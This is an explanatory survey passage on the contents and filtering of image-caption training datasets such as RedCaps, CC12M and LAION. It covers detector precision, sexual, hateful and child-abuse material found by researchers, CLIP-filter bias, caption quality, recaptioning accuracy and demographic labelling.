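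Some subreddit names make poor image labels. Pictures in r/perfectfit have nothing in common except that one thing fits exactly into another, such as a slice of lemon in a glass. The 7,500 pairs from r/superbowl mostly show owls, because the community reads its name as "superb owl".

### A larger vocabulary than CC3M

Desai and colleagues counted the different words that occur at least ten times in SBU, CC3M and RedCaps, and used software to sort them by part of speech.

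| Different items occurring at least ten times | SBU | CC3M | RedCaps | RedCaps divided by CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 28,989 | 21,223 | 95,777 | 4.5 |
| Proper nouns | 8,748 | 654 | 38,405 | 59 |
| Common nouns | 12,985 | 8,116 | 26,060 | 3.2 |
| Adjectives | 2,929 | 4,676 | 11,029 | 2.4 |
| Verbs | 2,497 | 3,467 | 6,019 | 1.7 |
| Three-word phrases | 99,687 | 287,017 | 866,243 | 3.0 |

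"RedCaps: Web-curated image-text data created by the people, for the people" presents the dataset's larger vocabulary as a sign that models trained on it should recognise a wider variety of things. The paper also acknowledges that CC3M replaces names, which lowers its noun counts and may explain why it has so few frequent words overall.

RedCaps has 4.5 times as many frequent words as CC3M, a difference of 74,554 words. Proper nouns make up 37,751 of that difference, or 51 per cent. Without them, RedCaps has 2.8 times as many frequent words as CC3M.

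Not all of that half is due to Google's processing, since RedCaps also has 3.6 times as many captions and would contain more names anyway. However, the filters Sharma and colleagues used against rare words and concepts would have reduced the number of common nouns as well.

SBU offers a way to estimate the whole effect, because its makers did not replace names. The number of different words in a collection usually follows a rule called Heaps' law,

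$$V = K n^{\beta}$$

where *V* is the number of different words, *n* is the amount of text, *K* is a constant and *β* is typically between 0.4 and 0.6 for English. The same growth rate should hold approximately for words that occur at least ten times. CC3M has 3.3 times as many captions as SBU. If *β* is 0.5 and captions in the two datasets are about equally long, CC3M should have about 28,989 × √3.3, or 52,700 frequent words. It has 21,223. The missing 31,400 or so amount to 42 per cent of the gap between CC3M and RedCaps, and letting *β* range from 0.4 to 0.6 gives between 34 and 51 per cent.

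By this estimate, Google's processing explains between a third and a half of the gap, and the size of RedCaps could explain the rest. With twelve times as many captions as SBU, RedCaps should have about 100,400 frequent words if *β* is 0.5, which is close to the actual 95,777. The estimate is rough, since it uses Flickr captions in place of unprocessed alt-text and SBU was also filtered. Still, it gives no reason to think Reddit titles have a richer vocabulary than other captions for the same amount of text.

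A better test would compare RedCaps with CC12M, which is about the same size. Changpinyo and colleagues kept the names of places and brands in CC12M, which would probably close much of the gap. Desai and colleagues compared the two datasets by number of image-caption pairs but did not count CC12M's words.

A larger vocabulary helps a model recognise things only if the words refer to something in the picture. Of the twenty most frequent common nouns in RedCaps, eight are about time: "day", "today", "year", "time", "week", "morning", "month" and "night". Another is "itap", short for "I took a picture". A photograph may show that it is night, but not that the poster took it today or has owned the cat for a year.

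The most frequent proper nouns are mainly places, with California first. "Jordan" is among the top twenty, and since r/sneakers is the sixth-largest community, many of those captions are probably about Nike's Air Jordan shoes rather than the country. Desai and colleagues found that "guy", "baby" and "boy" often accompany pictures of pets, so anyone who counts gendered words in RedCaps to study how captions describe men and women will also count captions about pets.

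## What automatic filters remove and what they miss

Desai and colleagues screened their 13.4 million Reddit posts for faces and nudity using detectors, programs that score each image from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is to show a particular thing. The RedCaps team removed every image that scored above 0.9 on either detector. A lower threshold would have caught more of the unwanted images but also thrown out more harmless ones. The team also removed any caption that contained a word from a list of offensive terms.

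The team then looked at 5,000 random images that each detector had flagged, and at 50,000 random images that had stayed in the dataset.

| Filter | Posts flagged | Correct, out of 5,000 checked | Missed, out of 50,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.2 million | 1,615 | 79 |
| Nudity and pornography | 87,000 | 65 | 1 |
| Offensive words | 24,000 | Not checked | Not checked |

The third column gives each detector's precision, the share of flagged images that show what the detector is meant to find. For faces, precision is 32 per cent. Most of the images flagged as faces showed masked faces, statues or animals, but the team removed every flagged image. This took about 390,000 pictures with a recognisable human face out of RedCaps, along with about 810,000 without one.

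The detector's precision for nudity is only 1.3 per cent, or about 76 false alarms for every real case, and most of the false alarms were harmless pictures with a lot of pink or beige in them. The detector wrongly flagged only about 86,000 of 13.4 million posts (0.6 per cent), but nudity was much rarer than that, at about one picture in 10,000, because the team had already left out NSFW communities and posts. The same detector would have much higher precision on a collection with more nudity.

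### Estimating what is left in RedCaps

The last column of the table shows how much the detectors missed. RedCaps has 12,011,111 images, about 240 times as many as the team checked, so the estimate for faces is

$$79 \times \frac{12{,}011{,}111}{50{,}000} \approx 19{,}000$$

The single nude image implies about 240 in the whole dataset. That picture showed bare buttocks and no identifiable face.

An estimate from one picture is very uncertain. Suppose a random sample of 50,000 images contains *λ* nude ones on average. The number in any one sample then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the value of *λ* that gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one or more, and the upper end is the value that gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one or none:

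$$1 - e^{-\lambda} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda \approx 0.025 \qquad\qquad e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda \approx 5.57$$

Multiplying both limits by 240 gives a range of 6 to about 1,340 nude images. The same method gives 15,000 to 24,000 images with faces. That range is much narrower relative to its estimate because it comes from a larger count, 79.

On these figures, the face detector removed about 390,000 real faces and left about 19,000, so it caught roughly 95 per cent. The nudity detector removed about 1,100 real cases. If only 6 remain, it caught nearly all of them, but if 1,340 remain, it caught fewer than half. The face count covers only identifiable faces, so RedCaps also contains an unknown number of people seen from behind or at a distance.

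Outside researchers have mostly studied LAION and CommonPool, which are much larger. Their work shows how filters fail on alt-text, but the rates they found do not apply to CC12M or RedCaps, because both were filtered differently and RedCaps takes its captions from Reddit instead of alt-text.

### Sexual content in LAION-400M

LAION labelled the images in LAION-400M as "unlikely", "unsure" or "NSFW" and said that less than 1 per cent were NSFW. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched the dataset using the search page LAION had published with it. Searches for ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "small" returned pornography, and some searches returned images of rape.

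The search page ranked images with CLIP, so the ranking might have been at fault rather than the dataset. The researchers therefore counted captions directly. They took every caption containing a given word and checked whether the caption or the image's address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex" and "hot".

| Word in caption | Captions | With one of the seven terms | Of those, labelled NSFW by LAION |
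|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that LAION's labels are unreliable. They acknowledge that their own test is also crude. "Hot" and "adult" have innocent uses, and if the program also matched parts of words, "hot" would have caught every address containing "photo". The percentages probably overstate the amount of pornography, but the searches clearly found a good deal of it.

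LAION's figure of less than 1 per cent could still be right, because the 11,782 "Desi" captions make up about 0.003 per cent of the dataset. The overall rate can be low even if the rate among pictures of particular groups of women is very high, and a model learns what "Desi" means from those 11,782 captions.

### Blocklists

Desai and colleagues filtered posts with a blocklist of about 400 offensive words and phrases, which removed fewer than 0.2 per cent of them. Blocklists are easy to run, and anyone can read the list and repeat the result. They also catch slurs attached to harmless images, which an image detector would miss. Birhane and colleagues found many harmless images in LAION-400M with offensive words in their captions.

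The RedCaps team did not check a sample of the removed captions because matching words is an exact operation. But a match shows only that a word is present, so a list that included "tit" would remove captions about the bird. Desai and colleagues acknowledge a more serious harm, that blocklists can suppress the language of marginalised groups who have reclaimed slurs as names for themselves. They accepted this because RedCaps is not meant to describe people. That is reasonable for a dataset made up largely of pets, food and plants, but it would be hard to defend for a general collection like LAION's.

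The loss is greater if a blocklist includes ordinary words for identities. Blocking "Latina" in LAION-400M would remove the 10,658 captions that contain a sexual term and about 27,000 that do not. Dodge and colleagues found a similar problem in C4, a large collection of web text, where a blocklist was more likely to remove passages that mentioned marginalised groups. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens when a model does the filtering.

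### Filtering by CLIP score

LAION and the DataComp group relied mainly on CLIP to choose which pairs to keep. The filter takes CLIP's two lists of numbers for a pair, **u** for the image and **v** for the text, and measures how well they match by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

LAION kept pairs with a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and lowered the cutoff to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The DataComp group kept the top-scoring 30 per cent of CommonPool, which meant a cutoff of 0.243 with the version of CLIP that Hong and colleagues studied.

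The score depends on the associations CLIP learned from OpenAI's private training data. Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. The one calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, so LAION-400M's filter would have kept only the second. An official portrait of Barack Obama passed with a caption claiming that he was born in Kenya but failed with an accurate one. The researchers looked for such cases, so these examples show that the filter can keep a false caption and reject an accurate one, but not how often this happens.

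Hong and colleagues measured how often the filter kept image-caption pairs from a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool. It kept pairs with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" in the caption less often than pairs with other identity words. It kept 61 per cent of pairs with "woman" or "women" in the caption, about twice the rate for the whole pool. The pattern resembles the one in C4, even though CLIP has no list of forbidden words.

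For the images, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 pictures and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. The gender and age labels are the software's guesses, and it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42 per cent before filtering and by 64 per cent after. Above the age of 20, pictures labelled male passed the filter more often than those labelled female, while the reverse was true among children and teenagers.

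Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because groups that start with fewer pictures also lose a larger share of them. Language fits this pattern. English made up 36 per cent of the captions they sampled, and 48 per cent of those passed, so it would make up about 57 per cent of the filtered set. The pattern did not hold for race when the researchers grouped faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race. The Latino and Black groups passed more often than the White group, which was by far the largest, and the Asian group passed least often.

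These results don't prove that CLIP filtering removes captions because of the group they mention. Some groups' pictures may come more often from websites with poor alt-text, and any filter that compares text with images would then remove more of them. In either case, the group is scarcer in the filtered training data. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank but did not always disappear. A more direct test would be to change only the identity word in a caption and score it again with the same picture, but they leave such experiments to later work.

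A sexually explicit caption may describe its picture accurately, so an unsafe pair can still get a high CLIP score. The DataComp group ran a filter for explicit text before releasing CommonPool. In about 400,000 of its pairs, Hong and colleagues found 4,104 from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as NSFW. They read the captions and judged 211 to be sexually explicit, of which 11 also passed the CLIP filter. Scaled up, the 211 captions correspond to more than 6 million in the full pool. The real number is probably higher, because they read only English captions from sites classed as NSFW.

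### Hateful captions in a larger LAION

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether LAION's later, much bigger collections were also worse. The researchers ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en, and counted each caption that scored above 0.5. The rate was 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M and 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en, an increase of 15 per cent. The researchers report a more cautious 12 per cent because they compare the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B-en.

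The classifier is imprecise. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a political headline about taxes and illegal immigrants that some readers would call hateful and others merely partisan. Such mistakes affect both datasets, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either dataset's rate.

The cause is less clear. Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded, and note that it also lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28. They tested neither explanation, so a larger dataset built with the old minimum might have been no more hateful than LAION-400M.

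They also checked whether LAION's NSFW score, which is based on the image alone, would remove the hateful captions. About 6 per cent of the images marked unsafe had hateful captions, compared with 0.24 per cent of the rest. Removing the unsafe images would therefore leave most of the hateful captions in place, including some that describe sexual violence against women but accompany inoffensive pictures. Filtering the text as well would catch more of them, but text classifiers make mistakes. Other researchers have found that hate-speech classifiers flag tweets in African-American English as abusive far more often than other tweets.

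### Child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B

People who used LAION's data had suspected for some time that it included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nobody had counted the images, partly because the law bars most researchers from searching for them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory combined several methods to count them without viewing any.

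Thiel began with the images that LAION's own classifier rated most likely to be unsafe, and sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares each image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, confirmed matches where it could. Thiel then searched LAION-5B for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of the confirmed ones, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check. Thiel also used a separate classifier to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list.

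According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. About 30 per cent of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked. In Hendrix's (2023) interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study had found.

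LAION had tried to keep child abuse images out with keywords and a classifier. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords made little sense. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to have learned, and people who post abuse images don't use the word. The classifier worked better, giving most of the confirmed images a very high unsafe score, but LAION left many high-scoring images in the dataset and published the scores so that users could do the filtering. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed every known abuse image by checking against child-protection organisations' lists as it collected the data.

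LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M in December 2023. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports comparing fingerprints of its images with more than 16 million supplied by the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study.

If LAION had removed only those links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions to find the abuse images. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other pairs that combined a very high unsafe score with suspicious words. A stricter version leaves out 176 million pairs, including most pornography.

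LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that larger estimates are therefore wrong, but it is an upper bound only for exact copies of abuse images that the partner organisations already knew about. The method misses copies that somebody has resized or re-saved. Some of the 2,236 links were probably dead, so the number of reachable images may have been lower. LAION now agrees with the other side that filters alone are not reliable enough and that anyone who collects images from the web should check them against the organisations' lists.

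Thiel's team scanned only LAION's data, Fortune (2023) reported, so other public datasets may contain such images too. A random check like the one on RedCaps would be very unlikely to find them. About one in every 6 million images in LAION-5B is a confirmed case, and at that rate a sample of 50,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including one. LAION could match its images without opening them because it had stored their fingerprints in 2023 for another purpose. The released tables for CC12M and RedCaps contain no fingerprints, so anyone running the same check would have to compute them from the images or send millions of image addresses to a service like PhotoDNA.

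## How well the captions describe their images

An image-caption pair can pass every filter even if the caption describes little of what is in the picture. Google's annotators judged about a quarter of the CC12M captions they checked to be a poor fit for their images. Poor captions usually relate to their images, but their writers had a purpose other than describing what is visible.

*Clue* (2020) groups image-caption pairs from CC3M by how the caption relates to the image. A caption may give the writer's reaction, discuss how someone made or presented the picture, or describe a longer activity that the photograph shows one moment of. *CORDIAL* (2025) also includes a "story" group in its definitions for this scheme, for background that makes sense without the picture. One caption can belong to several groups.

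### Where poor captions come from

Website owners write much of their alt-text to attract searches or sell things. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a photograph of three stacks of folded towels with the alt-text "Perfect 15 Incredible Small Bathroom Decorating Ideas". The phrase suits an article about bathrooms and would fit any of the article's pictures equally well. Some sites give many pictures the same label. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that 5.8 per cent of the pairs in its LAION-400M sample had exactly the same caption as at least one other pair.

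Other alt-text comes from software. *Concadia* (2021), a collection of Wikipedia images with their alt-text, leaves out images whose alt-text was only a file name or a filler such as "alt text". Google's grammar rules probably catch most such text, but they let through the "image may contain" captions that Desai and colleagues noticed in CC3M. These captions can be accurate, but they mention only what the software recognised.

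Alt-text for news photographs often includes facts that the images don't show. One example that Sharma and colleagues reproduce, for a photograph of a man clearing debris, gives the name of a damaged hotel, the town in Pakistan and the date. CC3M's rewriting removes such facts, but the resulting caption is often too general. A photograph of Justin Timberlake at a festival in Tennessee is captioned "pop artist performs at the festival in a city", which would fit many other concert pictures.

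Reddit titles often assume that the reader knows the community's habits. "Mlem" is internet slang for an animal sticking out its tongue, so "mlem!" describes a photograph of a dog only to people who know the word. In "itap of the taj mahal", "itap" stands for "I took a picture", and only "the taj mahal" describes what the image shows. "My mom tied this mouse", from r/crafts, is about something handmade, but a model could treat it as a caption about an animal.

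The five most common three-word phrases in RedCaps are "itap of a", "itap of the", "i don't", "one of my" and "this is my". None describes anything visible, whereas the list for SBU, the older Flickr dataset, includes "in the water" and "in the sky". Singla and colleagues used images from CC12M, CommonPool and RedCaps. They thought RedCaps had the best pictures but called its captions "non-descriptive".

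### What people leave out

Even accurate captions often omit the same kinds of information. People mention what is unusual or useful to their readers and skip what is obvious, a habit known as reporting bias. "Green banana", for example, is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", because readers already assume bananas are yellow. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) that someone at a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind the field.

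Captions often leave out positions, exact counts and absent objects. One explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. "A cat left of a dog" may be true, but it suggests that the position matters, and "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers care about the exact number. People don't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog unless someone expected to see parrots.

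Kamath and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-2B-en for words that express position, number, negation or order in time. A search for "right of" also finds "right of way", so they read 100 matching captions of each kind and counted only those where the word had the intended meaning and the image showed what it described. They did the same for COCO, a set of photographs that annotators described on request.

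| What the caption expresses | LAION-2B-en, keyword found | LAION-2B-en, estimate after reading | COCO, estimate after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Number | 8.8% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Order in time | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of LAION's captions. The estimates are rough, since a fixed list of keywords misses other wordings. The gap between LAION and COCO is still large for position and number, so people mention these more often when their task is to describe a picture. Negation and order in time are rare in both datasets, which suggests that a general request for a description isn't enough to get people to mention them.

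Collecting more alt-text would not change these percentages, because its writers would have the same habits. Kamath and colleagues give no separate figures for CC12M or RedCaps. Their explanation should apply at least as strongly to Reddit, where readers see the photograph next to the title.

### How many captions fit

Changpinyo and colleagues, who made CC12M, published the only estimate of how well its captions fit their images. They had two annotators rate 100 pairs on a scale from 1 ("no fit") to 5 ("perfect"), where 4 meant a good fit in awkward language. They counted scores of 4 and 5 as successes and compared the resulting success rate of 76.6 per cent with the 90.3 per cent reported for CC3M.

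The CC3M figure comes from a different test. Sharma and colleagues had professional raters mark about 4,000 pairs GOOD or BAD using common sense, with three raters per pair. Of these pairs, 96.9 per cent received at least one GOOD mark, 90.3 per cent received at least two, and 78.5 per cent received all three. The share therefore varies by 18 points depending on how many raters have to approve, which is more than the 13.7-point gap between the two datasets.

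Changpinyo and colleagues don't explain how they combined their two annotators' scores. Nor can 76.6 per cent be a share of either 100 pairs or 200 ratings, so they must have left some out or combined them in a less obvious way. The CC3M results can be converted to match two simple possibilities. If the CC12M figure is the share of all individual ratings that were good, the first result below is the equivalent for CC3M. If both annotators had to approve a caption, the equivalent is the second, the chance that two raters picked at random from the three would both mark a pair GOOD:

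$$\frac{96.9+90.3+78.5}{3} \approx 88.6\% \qquad\qquad 78.5+\frac{90.3-78.5}{3} \approx 82.4\%$$

The CC12M scale also passes clumsy wording, which a CC3M rater might have marked BAD, but fails captions that fit "somewhat", which the same rater might have marked GOOD. Some of CC3M's advantage may come from vagueness, because its raters saw captions after Google had removed the names and dates. A caption such as "pop artist performs at the festival in a city" is hard to fault, whereas an annotator who sees the original has to decide how to treat a festival and a date that the picture cannot confirm.

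A sample of 100 pairs also leaves a wide margin of error. At 95 per cent confidence it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.766\times 0.234}{100}} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8 points either way, compared with about 1 point for CC3M's much larger sample. The true share of good captions in CC12M could therefore be anywhere from 68 to 85 per cent. Applied to 12.4 million pairs, the estimate implies about 2.9 million poor captions, with a range of 1.9 to 3.9 million. This range allows only for luck in drawing the sample, not for how strict the two annotators were.

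CC12M's captions probably fit their images less well than CC3M's, as one would expect from looser filters. The top of CC12M's range is below 88.6 per cent. But it is above 82.4 per cent, so if both annotators had to approve each caption, the difference could be due to chance. Google removed captions that failed the GOOD or BAD test from CC3M's test set but not from its training set, where about 320,000 captions would fail if the rate were the same.

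RedCaps has no comparable figure. Desai and colleagues support their choice of Reddit with word and phrase counts and the performance of models trained on the data, not with ratings of how well the titles match the pictures.

### Captions that repeat printed text

For LAION, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 pairs by hand according to what in the image matched the caption.

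| What in the image matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Visible content, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Visible content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both visible content and printed text | 19.1% |
| Printed text only | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

The caption matches the visible content in 75.6 per cent of the pairs. This is close to CC12M's 76.6 per cent only by coincidence, because the two figures come from different tests. Maini and colleagues accepted any connection between the caption and what the image shows, which is easier to meet than CC12M's test of a good fit. But they counted a book cover captioned with the book's title as matching only the printed text, while a CC12M annotator might well have approved it.

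Few captions are completely unrelated to their images, and Maini and colleagues attribute most of those cases to missing images. LAION had already used CLIP to remove pairs that didn't seem to match, so unfiltered alt-text would probably contain more unrelated captions.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B-en. It found text in 54.6 per cent of them, and in a third of all the images at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. About 15 per cent of caption words exactly matched a word in the image, rising to about 30 per cent with near matches, which allow for misread letters. Maini and colleagues' two categories with matching text make up 40 per cent of pairs. This is somewhat more than the third found by the software, perhaps because a person can read lettering that the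 software misses.

A title is a sensible caption for a book cover, but it teaches a model to read rather than to recognise what things look like. LAION's filter made pairs whose captions repeat text in the image more common. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from images that contained it, the average CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead erased patches shaped like the text in other images, the average fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. LAION required a minimum score of 0.28, so a few printed words could decide whether a pair stayed in the dataset.

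These proportions may not hold for CC12M or RedCaps, since neither team filtered with CLIP. Printed text is probably less common in RedCaps, because Desai and colleagues looked for subreddits with photographs rather than memes and screenshots.

### Writing new captions with a model

Recaptioning avoids many of these problems. A program sends each image to a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) with an instruction such as "Write a detailed caption describing the image", then stores the model's answer as the new caption.

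Singla and colleagues built PixelProse this way from about 9.1 million CC12M images, 6.2 million from CommonPool and 1.2 million from RedCaps. For each image, they gave Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision one of five instructions to describe such things as the objects, their positions, the style of the picture and any text in it. The new captions average 106 words, compared with 19 for the originals. In the new caption for the towels, the pink stack is on the left, the blue in the middle and the white on the right.

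Recaptioning with Gemini addresses most of the causes of poor captions, because Gemini describes the picture whether the old text was a search phrase, a file name or a joke. It can also reduce reporting bias if the instruction asks for the missing information. Kamath and colleagues compared human-written captions of the same COCO photographs and found that the instructions for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as COCO's instructions did. For some pictures, Singla and colleagues also had Gemini mention objects that were absent, because web captions rarely do.

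Recaptioning in PixelProse does not remove the overlap with printed text, because Gemini was instructed to copy out any words it found in the image. In a check of 100 images with text, the new captions gave the text correctly for 76, incorrectly for 4 and not at all for 20. Copying also left the new captions with more phone numbers and e-mail addresses than the originals, and Singla and colleagues had to search for phone numbers and remove them.

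Names are harder to keep in generated captions. Without the original caption, a captioning model may write "white marble mausoleum" where a Reddit user wrote "taj mahal". Singla and colleagues therefore included the original caption in some randomly chosen instructions. For CC12M, this can restore the names of places and products but not of people, since Google had already replaced most of those with PERSON. A new caption based only on the photograph would also omit the date and the hotel in a news caption. Leaving out such details makes the caption easier to learn from, but the dataset loses information that no model can recover from the image.

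### How accurate the new captions are

Singla and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini sometimes invents details but did not measure how often. In 2026, Oh and colleagues published an audit that did, along with four other properties of recaptioned data. Their five measures cover:

- the length of the captions
- how much of the wording in real users' requests to image generators also appears in the captions
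- the number of separate claims each caption makes about its image
- how repetitive the captions are
- how many of the claims the image supports.

Oh and colleagues assessed only the first 64 words of each caption to make long and short captions comparable. One of Alibaba's Qwen models split this text into single claims, such as an object, a colour or a count. That model and Google's Gemma then separately checked each claim against the image. For CC12M, the researchers compared four sets of new captions on the same 4,494 images, and people checked a small sample of the claims.

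| New captions for CC12M | Claims per caption | Unsupported, according to Qwen | Unsupported, according to Gemma | Rejected by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelProse | 12.6 | 12.9% | 16.1% | 6 of 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10.8 | 6.9% | 9.7% | 2 of 47 |
| Oh and colleagues' own | 15.2 | 3.0% | 6.6% | 0 of 111 |
| Short captions by Qwen3-VL | 6.4 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1 of 20 |

On these figures, a typical PixelProse caption contains between 1.6 and 2 unsupported claims in its first 64 words, and probably more in its full text. The other three sets do better, probably in part because PixelProse used an early version of Gemini. The short captions contain the fewest errors but also the least information.

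Oh and colleagues audited their own captions alongside their competitors', and they used Qwen models to write their own captions, extract the claims and do half of the checking. Gemma, which comes from a different developer, ranked the four sets in the same order, so bias towards their own captions is a less likely explanation. The human check is too small to settle much, because six rejections out of 39 are compatible with a true rate between about 6 and 30 per cent.

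The wording of the instruction affects the captions, as does the choice of model. Oh and colleagues had their captioning model describe the CC12M images again, this time simply telling it to be as descriptive as possible. The new captions were much longer but contained only 11.3 claims in their first 64 words, down from 15.2. They were also slightly more accurate, with 2.2 per cent of claims unsupported according to Qwen and 4.5 per cent according to Gemma. Including more details in the same space seems to introduce a few more mistakes.

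The audit did not include CC12M's original alt-text, so it cannot show whether the new captions are more accurate than the ones they replaced. The new captions are more detailed, but each added detail could be wrong, and some of the old captions were fine. For example, the textbook heading about plant organs in Aubin and colleagues' collection is correct, but one model's new caption for the drawing changes the label "internode" to "intermodal cell". Another model's caption adds that a root hair cell is not an epidermal cell. Root hairs do grow from epidermal cells, as a third model's caption correctly describes.

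New captions also tend to sound alike. Every PixelProse caption in the audit opens with a stock phrase, because Singla and colleagues prompted Gemini to start with "This image displays:". About 65 per cent begin with one of the hundred most common five-word openings. When Oh and colleagues ignored articles and stock phrases, the figure fell to 8 per cent, so a user could remove most of this repetition with a simple program. A model's tendency to mention certain things and omit others is harder to remove, which is partly why Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models.

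Recaptioning also adds descriptions of people that the original text may have left out. One of the five PixelProse instructions tells Gemini to mention age, gender and race, which it can only guess from appearance. Gemini also seems to mention age and gender unprompted. One caption describes "a young woman" in bed with a cat and ends by naming the emotion in the picture, which suggests it was written in response to the instruction about emotions. That instruction does not mention age or gender.

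## Who is shown and what is written about them

Changpinyo and colleagues based their statement that CC12M has "no large biases" on how often words for gender, age, race and ethnicity occur with each other and with other words in the captions. They published no counts and did not say how uneven a pairing would have to be to count as a large bias. They also took the variety of websites in the dataset as a sign that no single community had skewed it. They are more cautious in their supplement, where they suggest that CC12M's broad vocabulary makes bias less severe but warn that models can amplify whatever bias remains.

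Counting words in captions cannot show who is in the pictures. If 100 captions read "PERSON speaks at an energy conference" and 90 of the pictures show men, a word count would not detect the imbalance, because none of the captions mentions gender. Google made such cases more common by replacing names in captions. Some of the counted words are also ambiguous. "Black" and "white" probably describe dresses and sofas more often than people.

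Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined the pictures instead. They worked mainly on LAION-400M but ran the same programs on CC12M, where they found 12.4 million people in 4.2 million images, at least a third of the dataset. The mix of people was close to LAION-400M's, but a higher share were labelled White and more pictures showed men and women together. The pictures are skewed, though Google's statement about words may be accurate. The detailed figures come from LAION-400M and CC3M.

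### People in CC3M, labelled by hand

Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, hired people to label part of CC3M and released the labels as PHASE. A detector found people in 24 per cent of the 2.1 million training images they could still download. They took a random selection of the images with people, plus all such images from CC3M's smaller validation set. After discarding detection boxes that held no person, several people or a drawing, they had 35,347 people in 18,889 images.

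Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled each person, and the majority label counted. For age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, the workers saw only the person cut out of the picture, so that a background such as a kitchen or an office would not influence their answers. For emotion and activity, they saw the whole picture.

Of the people shown, 63.6 per cent were judged to be men and 35.1 per cent to be women. By ethnicity, 62.5 per cent were labelled White, and no other group exceeded 10 per cent. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1 for the palest skin to type 6 for the darkest, 47.1 per cent were rated type 2. Almost half appeared to be between 30 and 64.

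There were 13,651 White men in the sample and only 823 Black women. If gender and ethnicity were unrelated, the overall shares would predict about 14,050 White men (0.636 × 0.625 × 35,347), close to the actual count. CC3M has many White men because it has many men and many White people, and there is no sign that White men are overrepresented beyond that.

Activities differ much more between men and women. The workers labelled 42.8 per cent of the women in CC3M as posing, compared with 21 per cent of the men, and 5.1 per cent of the women as doing sport, compared with 26.9 per cent of the men. Combined with the overall shares, these figures imply that women make up slightly more than half of the people posing but about a tenth of those doing sport. Women also tended to look happy and men neutral.

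### How far the workers agreed

Garcia and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often the workers agreed and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would have agreed by chance. The score is 1 if they always agreed and 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

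| Label | All three workers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Activity | 61.8% | 0.65 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| Age group | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 50.9% | 0.41 |
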